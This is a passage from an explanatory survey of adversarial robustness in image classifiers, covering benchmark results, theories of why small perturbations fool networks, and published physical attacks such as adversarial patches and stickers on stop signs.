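Two newer results are close. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% with a vision transformer, a network that splits the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The transformer also has the highest clean accuracy of the leading models. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image, smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, and pass the result to an adversarially trained network. They claim second place under AutoAttack, but the RobustBench maintainers ask for defences without randomness. Random defences often make gradients harder to use without improving robustness much. A version of AutoAttack that allows for the randomness lowered the result from 74.32%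 to 73.00%. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues suspect that gradient masking explains some of their method's advantage against larger perturbations.

| CIFAR-10 model, L∞ budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | After an attack suited to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | n/a |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None listed |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | None listed |
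| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | None reported |
| Stalder and colleagues | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Differences of about one percentage point in this table mean little, because every figure is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy and some models have been attacked harder than others.

### ImageNet and the effect of more data

For ImageNet at 4/255, the best model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may be too high. Outside that comparison, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion web images and reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If this network were the sign recogniser and did equally well on signs, AutoAttack would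 find an error within four levels per pixel value for about 15% of the pictures the network normally gets right.

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of more data from that of longer training by training the same network on ImageNet and on a version about ten times larger, showing it the same total number of images each time. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 54.7% with ImageNet and 56.1% with the larger version. A larger network trained on a billion images with over twenty times the computation reached 68.2%, so most of the improvement came from increasing data, model size and training together.

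Additional data makes a much bigger difference on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues used an image generator to produce 50 million more. Their network scored 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on the real images alone, and 73.77% when nine in ten training images were generated. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.16% to 94.40%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how high robust accuracy can go by training networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitting a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. These figures are extrapolations from the training methods of 2024, and better methods could change them.

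Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had made against their best network, and the original label no longer fitted about 10% of them, which partly explains the 90% ceiling. At 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8 levels is sometimes enough to make a horse stop looking like a horse. A realistic target on this test is therefore nearer 90% than 100%. The human study was small, but the best models fall about 15 points short of even this lower target.

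### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes than undefended models when nobody is attacking them. Bunzel measured this for 186 models from RobustBench, comparing each with the best undefended model on the same dataset and, where published figures allowed, with an undefended network of the same design.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy vs best undefended model | Clean accuracy vs same design |
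|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

The comparison with the best undefended model exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because that model may have a better design or far more training data. The last column gives a fairer comparison, although it covers only 90 of the 186 models. The figures are also averages over several years of research, and the newest models lose less accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network on RobustBench, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million generated images, and both differences might have helped an undefended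 network too.

Whether adversarial training is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on whether the sign recogniser's makers expect an attacker. Without one, losing several points of clean accuracy raises the error rate in use for little benefit. However, the makers' promise also covers the rare images that adversarial training corrects.

### Perturbations the models were not trained for

A robust accuracy applies to one norm and one budget, though robustness can partly carry over to other norms. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against L∞ perturbations, yet its accuracy was 70.4% against L2 perturbations of size 2 and 46.7% against perturbations with a budget of 75 in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The best earlier L∞-trained models in their comparison had 56.2% and 33.8%, respectively.

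Other departures from the attack used in training do more damage. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) computed a perturbation with the old gradient-sign method and slightly transformed it before adding it to the image. Models that had withstood AutoAttack, a far stronger attack, were vulnerable to this one. Amerehi and Healy conclude that defences may generalise poorly beyond the threat models their developers assumed.

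*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader kind of robustness by exposing 36 models to visible changes, such as coloured geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. None of these changes were computed from the model's gradient. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so part of the 3.2-point fall may be due to size. The researchers also trained networks on images with geometric masks, and these networks learned to cope with new mask shapes but not new mask colours. Six people shown masked images averaged over 93% correct at every level of difficulty.

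*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) removed the limit on the size of the change. For each pair of adversarially trained ImageNet models, the researchers adjusted the inputs of an image generator until the two models gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the 1,008 images. Each of the four models agreed with people 48.6–51.3% of the time on the images designed to divide it from another model. The majority choice of other people predicted a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time.

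The 50% figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The two models in a pair always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given person, and the average over all four models has to be 50%. One model could still have been nearly always right and another nearly always wrong, but none stood out. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

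## Why errors lie close to almost every valid image

An undefended network can classify about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, yet changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels can make it misclassify practically every one. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none has become the consensus, according to *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Which explanation is right matters to the sign recogniser's makers, because they cannot keep their promise if every classifier of large images must have such errors. A better network might let them keep it if the errors come from the way current networks are built and trained.

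### A tiny error rate in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues suspected that errors lie so close to valid images because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), they tested this idea on data simple enough to analyse, points on two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre. The classifier receives a point's coordinates and must predict which sphere the point is on. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3, so a rule that checks whether a point's distance from the centre exceeds, for example, 1.15 would classify every point correctly. Neural networks trained on such points reach a very low error rate but don't quite learn this rule.

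Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere's surface that a network gets wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error has an upper limit, which depends on $\mu$ and the number of dimensions $d$ but not on the network. To see why, imagine arranging the errors to be as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement is a single round cap, like the ice around a pole. Any other shape of the same size comes closer to most of the surface. But in many dimensions almost all of the surface lies near the equator, because each coordinate of a random point is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. A cap that covers a share $\mu$ of the surface therefore begins at a height of about

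$$h \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. A typical point lies near the equator, roughly $h$ from the cap.

For an error rate of one in a million, $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is 4.75. In 500 dimensions, a typical point is then within about 0.21 of an error, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

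The theorem does not apply to a model that makes no errors, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues say that it reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they make a few errors at all. On the spheres, those errors are avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. This connects nearly all points on the inner sphere to one another, while points on the outer sphere, typically 1.84 apart, stay isolated, and this difference is enough to build a robust classifier. More familiar methods fail. For example, copying the label of the nearest known point gives wrong answers on the outer sphere, because its points are usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to each other.

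*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon. In a simple case, suppose the boundary between two answers is flat near a photograph, and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value causes an error 1% of the time. The nearest error is then $2.33\sigma$ from the photograph. A noisy copy of an ImageNet picture is about $388\sigma$ from the original, more than 160 times as far. Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million would move the nearest error out to only $4.75\sigma$.

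*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares directed and random changes to real images. For each image, the researchers recorded the smallest perturbation that made their attack succeed. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to two, five or ten times as large. The table gives results for test images. The CIFAR-10 and traffic sign figures are medians over two-class tasks.

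| Images | Vulnerable to the attack | Of these, misclassified under random changes up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 94.2% | n/a | n/a | 2.5% |

Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and at a distance $\varepsilon$, a random perturbation from a ball of radius $\delta$ crosses it with probability at most

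$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For the traffic signs, which have 2,700 pixel values, a random perturbation ten times as long as the attack's would cause an error less than once in a million tries if the boundaries were flat. In 2,000 tries per image, random noise should therefore have found errors for about 0.1% of the vulnerable signs, but it found them for 36%. Either the boundaries are far from flat or the attack missed much closer errors. On small images, random testing works better than the theory predicts, though it still finds far fewer errors than an attack does.

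Sutton and colleagues explain how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile using two balls of radius 1, one for each class, with centres only $2\varepsilon$ apart. In three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely, and guessing the class from the nearer centre would be wrong nearly half the time. In $n$ dimensions, a random point in a ball is typically only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the centre, measured along the line between the two centres, so when $n$ is large, few points lie past the midpoint. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the guess is right at least 98.9% of the time if the balls are evenly filled. For the same reason, nearly every point is only about 0.05 from the boundary between the classes.

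### Whether photographs meet the theorems' assumptions

The two-ball argument assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly through its ball. Sutton and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption, but its bounds depend on how the data are distributed around the boundary, which nobody knows for photographs.

Another theorem, which Shafahi and colleagues published in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), makes the role of this assumption explicit. Take a class of images in the cube $[0,1]^n$, and any classifier that assigns this class to less than half of the cube. A random image of the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within a distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

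$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. If the class filled the cube evenly, $U$ would be 1, and a perturbation of length 1 would be enough to reach an error from over 99% of its images. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, that perturbation changes each pixel value by less than one level. But the bound weakens as $U$ grows, and $U$ is huge if the images of a class are packed into a tiny part of the cube.

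In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how tightly real classes are packed. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them. For each class, they found a box that contained all its images and wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume shrinks faster than exponentially as images get larger. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is informative only if $\pi$ times the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds $\lambda$. Successful attacks typically had mean squared changes between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, which is too small by a factor of more than 2,000. The values of $\lambda$ are rough, because the researchers had to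 add thousands of flipped, rotated and cropped copies to each class to compute a volume, but even a large error would not close the gap.

A theorem by Fawzi and colleagues (2018) covers images from a generator that smoothly turns random codes into pictures, which occupy very little volume. The theorem's guarantee is weaker when the codes have fewer dimensions. Photographs of one class may vary substantially in only about 20 directions, according to measurements described below. On a unit sphere in 20 dimensions instead of 500, errors that cover a millionth of the surface can be almost 1 away from a typical point, a large enough change to notice.

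These results allow for a robust classifier but don't prove that one exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain that the classes must also be far enough apart, which is generally intractable to check for real photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls the sphere theorem a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

Larger images are easier to attack, as the theorems predict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on versions of the same pictures at different resolutions. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and over 20 for AI-generated pictures. Each pixel value needed to change less, which makes the perturbation harder to see, but the total length of the perturbation didn't fall, because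 the larger images have 39 times as many values. Since the theorems' assumptions fail on these images, the trend needs another explanation, and the researchers leave open how much of it comes from the data and how much from the design of the networks.

### Directions that training leaves uncontrolled

A network with random weights has not been trained on any data, so its fragility can only come from its design. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel prove that random convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are fragile. The sign of a score determines which of two answers the network gives. For any image, with a probability of at least 95% over the random weights, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the answer. If most pixel values are well away from zero, that step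 is $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the image, up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet pictures, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 1/388.

The proof rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The score is at most some constant $a$ in size. Its gradient has a length of at least $C$, and within a distance of $2a/C$ from the image, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$. Following the gradient downhill over that distance therefore lowers a positive score by at least

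$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. A negative score can be raised in the same way. None of these constants grows with the size of the image, whereas the length of the image does.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero. More seriously, it shows that networks are fragile before training, when their answers are meaningless, and training changes their weights. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but does not directly penalise sensitivity to changes that never occur among them.

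In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how such sensitivity can develop. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of pixels whose values were the same in every image. These pixels carry no information about the object, but they helped the network train and raised clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. Under AutoAttack, which could also change the inserted pixels, accuracy was 0%. When they reset the inserted pixels to their fixed values after the attack, accuracy recovered to 86.25%, which shows that the attack had worked almost entirely through pixels that never varied during training.

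Resetting the pixels is not much of a defence, because the attack did not take the reset into account. The ordinary network, without inserted pixels, was also vulnerable, with an accuracy of 0.01% under attack. So the inserted pixels can't be the only source of fragility, but they show that a network may become extremely sensitive in directions that its training data contain no information about.

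### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Photographs of cats may share faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that works. An attacker can then change these patterns without visibly changing the cat.

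To make this precise, take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\text{useful: } \ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

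A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong:

1. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as cat.
2. Using the gradient of an ordinary trained network, they added a small perturbation that made the network answer "cat".
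3. They labelled the altered image "cat", though people still saw a dog, and did the same with the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new network classified about 63% of the ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class in a fixed order, so every dog image was labeled as a frog. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero, but accuracy was about 44%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same patterns.

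Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, with adversarial examples constructed so that they would not transfer. Training on these did not teach a new network to recognise ordinary images, so the relabelling experiment shows only that some perturbations contain predictive patterns. Daniely and Mehalel's random networks are fragile without having learned any patterns, which also counts against a purely data-based explanation. As further evidence against it, Gao and colleagues cite networks that were still highly fragile under stronger attacks after training on data from which researchers had tried to remove the non-robust features.

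Gao and colleagues, at the University of Iowa, propose an alternative explanation, which they call feature compression. A network may choose between two classes using only a few of the directions in which they differ, so an attacker needs to change the image only along those directions. For example, if a recogniser told stop signs from speed-limit signs by the edge of a single letter, an attacker would need to change only that edge.

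Gao and colleagues' simplest theorem uses $d$ training points, each with $d$ random coordinates and its own class. These points are almost certainly at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest training point can withstand any perturbation up to half that length, which is about 39 when $d$ is 3,072. The theorem compares this classifier with a two-layer linear network that outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class at each training point. A perturbation of roughly constant length, regardless of $d$, can change the network's answer. The network is thus less robust than the nearest-point rule by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gap between random and worst-case noise can't by itself explain fragility, because the nearest-point rule also has such a gap but is far more robust.

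In a related task with 12-dimensional inputs, the smallest perturbation that changed a trained network's answer averaged 36% of what the best classifier would withstand, close to the predicted 33%. This average covers 18 linear networks, selected from 50 because they fitted the training data perfectly and their weights roughly matched the theory's assumptions. Gao and colleagues also report a good match for ImageNet networks. However, the theorems are still far from describing photographs, because photographs are not random points and picking the nearest training image is a poor way to recognise what a photograph shows.

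Lu told the University of Iowa (2026) that non-robust features in the training data are not the only cause of fragility. In the paper, Gao and colleagues suggest that such features may be parts of robust ones, so a developer who removed them from the data might discard information that a robust classifier needs. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey and colleagues (2026) describe a related conflict between a network's robustness and its compressibility, which persists under adversarial training.

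### The inputs a network accepts as a cat

A network that checks only a few directions will accept inputs that vary freely in all the others. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured how large the resulting set of accepted inputs is. For a class $c$, they define the network's perceptual manifold as all inputs to which the network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence:

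$$\text{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. To estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, they used the participation ratio

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is exactly $k$. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real photographs of a class, it was about 10, and a second method based on the distances between neighbouring samples gave about 20.

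The same gap appears in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures to score how well an image matches a text. For the text "a photo of a bedroom", the accepted set had a participation ratio of more than 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Replacing the text with gibberish gave practically the same result. The gap therefore isn't limited to networks trained with a fixed list of classes. However, the researchers accepted only images that scored at least 0.6, while ordinary photographs score about 0.3 for short descriptions. The measured set therefore contains only images that CLIP scores far above typical photographs, and samples from it look like noise.

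A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to nearly every point. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term adds 1/6 for each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. That is still much too far for an imperceptible attack. A perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8 levels has a squared length of only about 3. The ellipsoid shows why more dimensions bring the set closer, but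 not why errors are as close as they are.

Salvatore and colleagues then predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and that these manifolds would be farther from a random starting image. Both predictions held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, some 25 times that of real photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for dog, horse and deer were between 80 and 140, and some samples for these classes looked like the animals. Samples from most other classes and networks still looked like noise.

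The number of dimensions can't be the only factor. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, only slightly below that of a network with no robustness. A high ratio may also partly measure the fragility it is supposed to explain, because the samples start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, the samples will be almost the same as the noise, and their ratio will be close to 3,072. Adversarial training could also reduce fragility and the number of dimensions together, without one causing the other.

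### Comparisons with human vision

People are an obvious test for the claim that any classifier of high-dimensional images must have adversarial examples. They classify the same photographs and occasionally make mistakes, so a theorem that covered every imperfect classifier of photographs would cover them too. But nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so researchers can only compute perturbations against networks and test whether those perturbations also fool people, which is a much weaker attack.

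Some adversarial examples transfer slightly from networks to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled several networks at once. They showed people the altered images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes than on the unaltered images. Turning the perturbation upside down before adding it made it less effective, so poorer image quality alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

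Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture contained no cat. People chose the version that networks would call a cat somewhat more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels.

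Both experiments support the idea that networks and people respond to some of the same faint patterns. The effects on people are far smaller, though. People showed a slight preference in a forced choice, while a network can confidently mistake a washer for a safe. These experiments can't rule out that a perturbation computed for a particular person would have a much larger effect, but they give no reason to think that human vision is as fragile as an undefended network.

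Adversarial training makes networks more like people in some respects. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which images designed to control the responses of adversarially trained networks also affected what people saw and activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. In earlier work with small images, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network when it and an ordinary network gave different answers. Reznik and colleagues point out that these effects require only a partial overlap between a network's categories and a person's.

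In their own experiment, robust models disagreed about generated images while people largely agreed, which suggests that the overlap is partial. For images designed using two other models, each of the four models predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than other people's choices did. For images designed using the model itself and one other, a measure that also took confidence into account found a weak positive match with people for the two convolutional models. Adversarial training had made all four models resistant to changes of up to 4 levels per pixel value around ordinary photographs, but it had not given them human category boundaries farther away, where an image can differ from every training photograph and still clearly show a lion.

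## Altered signs, patches and patterns on real objects

The sign recogniser's makers can keep attackers away from the image files, but they can't stop anyone from putting stickers on a sign, hanging a poster beside it or painting a fence behind it. In 2017, researchers showed that such attacks work on research models. Cars on sale have proved harder to fool, with some striking exceptions.

### What a physical attack has to survive

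A perturbation computed for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles to attacking a road sign. The distance and angle change continuously as a car approaches. A sign 50 metres away covers about a hundredth as many pixels as it does at 5 metres, so the fine details of a pattern disappear. Light, weather and dirt on the camera alter the colours. Printers cannot reproduce every colour an attacker might compute, and cameras cannot register the faintest differences. The attacker also has no control over the background.

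The method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* builds these variations into the search. The attacker looks for a surface pattern that works on average over many simulated photographs:

$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log p\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the object's original colouring, $x'$ is the altered colouring and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. Each $t$ is a random combination of viewing angle, distance, lighting, printing error and camera noise. The function $d$ measures how different the two versions look, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference.

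The search samples 40 views at a time. For each view, a graphics program renders the object, and the classifier's gradient shows which changes to the rendered pixels would make the target label more probable. With the view fixed, every rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the search can easily convert this gradient into one for the surface colours. Changes that help from one angle and hurt from another largely cancel out, and after many steps the resulting pattern works from most angles.

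In simulation, the method produced 200 altered objects, from ten shapes with 20 target labels each. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 83.4% of new views. It was then tested on 100 real photographs each of the 3D-printed turtle and baseball. It labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It classified unaltered prints of the same objects correctly. Fooling a classifier under more kinds of variation generally requires a larger, more noticeable change to the object's surface.

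The equivalent for the sign recogniser would be a newly made stop sign with slightly wrong colours, which isn't damaged in any ordinary sense. To exclude it, the recogniser's makers would have to limit the declared domain to officially issued signs, but a camera image doesn't show who issued a sign.

### Patches that work in any scene

The turtle's pattern was computed for one turtle, whereas Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that works in scenes its designer has never seen. Their search again maximises an average, but this time over different photographs as well as the sticker's position, size and rotation. The sticker completely replaces part of the image, so it doesn't have to be faint. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the printed sticker on the table, it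 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues trained patches against five ImageNet classifiers together, and also against four of them to test whether the patches would transfer to the fifth. They did, but a patch usually had to be larger to fool a classifier it hadn't been trained against. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, was much less effective. A printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

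"Adversarial Patch" suggests that its attack, which makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster, exploits the classification task. A classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to pick the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If so, a system that labels each object separately should report an extra toaster but still find the banana. A sign recogniser that gives one answer for the whole picture would be more vulnerable, and its specification allows pictures with a patch on the wall beside the sign.

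In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested how patches affect later networks. They pasted existing patches, which had been optimised against three older convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, onto 5,000 ImageNet pictures. In some tests, they also added noise of a kind that cameras can produce, such as impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. The table gives accuracy for five of the ten networks tested.

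| Network | Type | Clean | Patch | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 76.08% | 29.78% | 1.64% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 78.30% | 46.45% | 2.72% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 82.70% | 60.85% | 12.49% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 85.10% | 82.68% | 62.84% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | 85.74% | 83.71% | 66.09% |

The patches had little effect on the transformers, but nobody had designed them to fool a transformer, so the result may show only that patches transfer poorly between the two types of network. Noise alone also lowers accuracy, which explains part of the drop in the last column. It can't explain all of it, because Kumar and Agarwal found that adding impulse noise raised the patches' success rate on ResNet-18 from 46% to 77%.

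A separate program, or detector, can try to spot patches before the image reaches the classifier. Detectors that used features from VGG-16 recognised a patch about 99% of the time if they had trained on that patch. Detectors that used a transformer's features did better on unfamiliar patches, so a developer who chose a detector by its score on known patches would have picked the one that is worse at catching new ones.

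### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two sign classifiers that they had built themselves, using knowledge of the weights. The first distinguished 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy on unaltered signs. The second was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and reached 95.7%. To decide where to put stickers, the researchers first searched for a change anywhere on the sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes clustered in certain regions, and the researchers then ran a second search only within those regions. The stickers resembled graffiti, which most people ignore.

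In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign along a straight track at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. They counted a success only when the classifier output the speed limit they had chosen.

| Alteration | Classifier | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
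|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling words | American signs | 66.7% | n/a |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

For these results, the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand, so the classifier did not have to find it. When they used looser, partly random crops, the rectangular stickers still caused an error in 90% of cases on one classifier and 100% on the other, but the classifiers output the intended speed limit in only 70% and 60% of cases. The experiments did not include a detector, which has to locate signs in a full picture, or the sign recognition system of any actual car. They also did not include an attacker who lacks the network's weights.

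Defining "undamaged" to exclude stickers would make the specification less useful, because real signs often carry stickers and graffiti, and the makers would promise nothing about those signs. The poster is a harder case because it looks like a slightly faded stop sign, so a customer could reasonably think it meets the specification.

Researchers soon disputed whether the missing detector mattered. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that a classifier for neatly cropped signs is useful only as part of a detector, and that detectors are harder to attack. A detector draws its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly,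 so the pattern shifts and changes size within the box from one frame to the next. The attacked classifiers also used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few stickers cover much of the image of the sign.

Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that detectors were immune. Eykholt and colleagues soon showed that they were vulnerable by extending their method to the YOLO detector. Before the end of 2017, Lu and two of the same co-authors had also published physical signs that fooled detectors.

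### Four commercial cars

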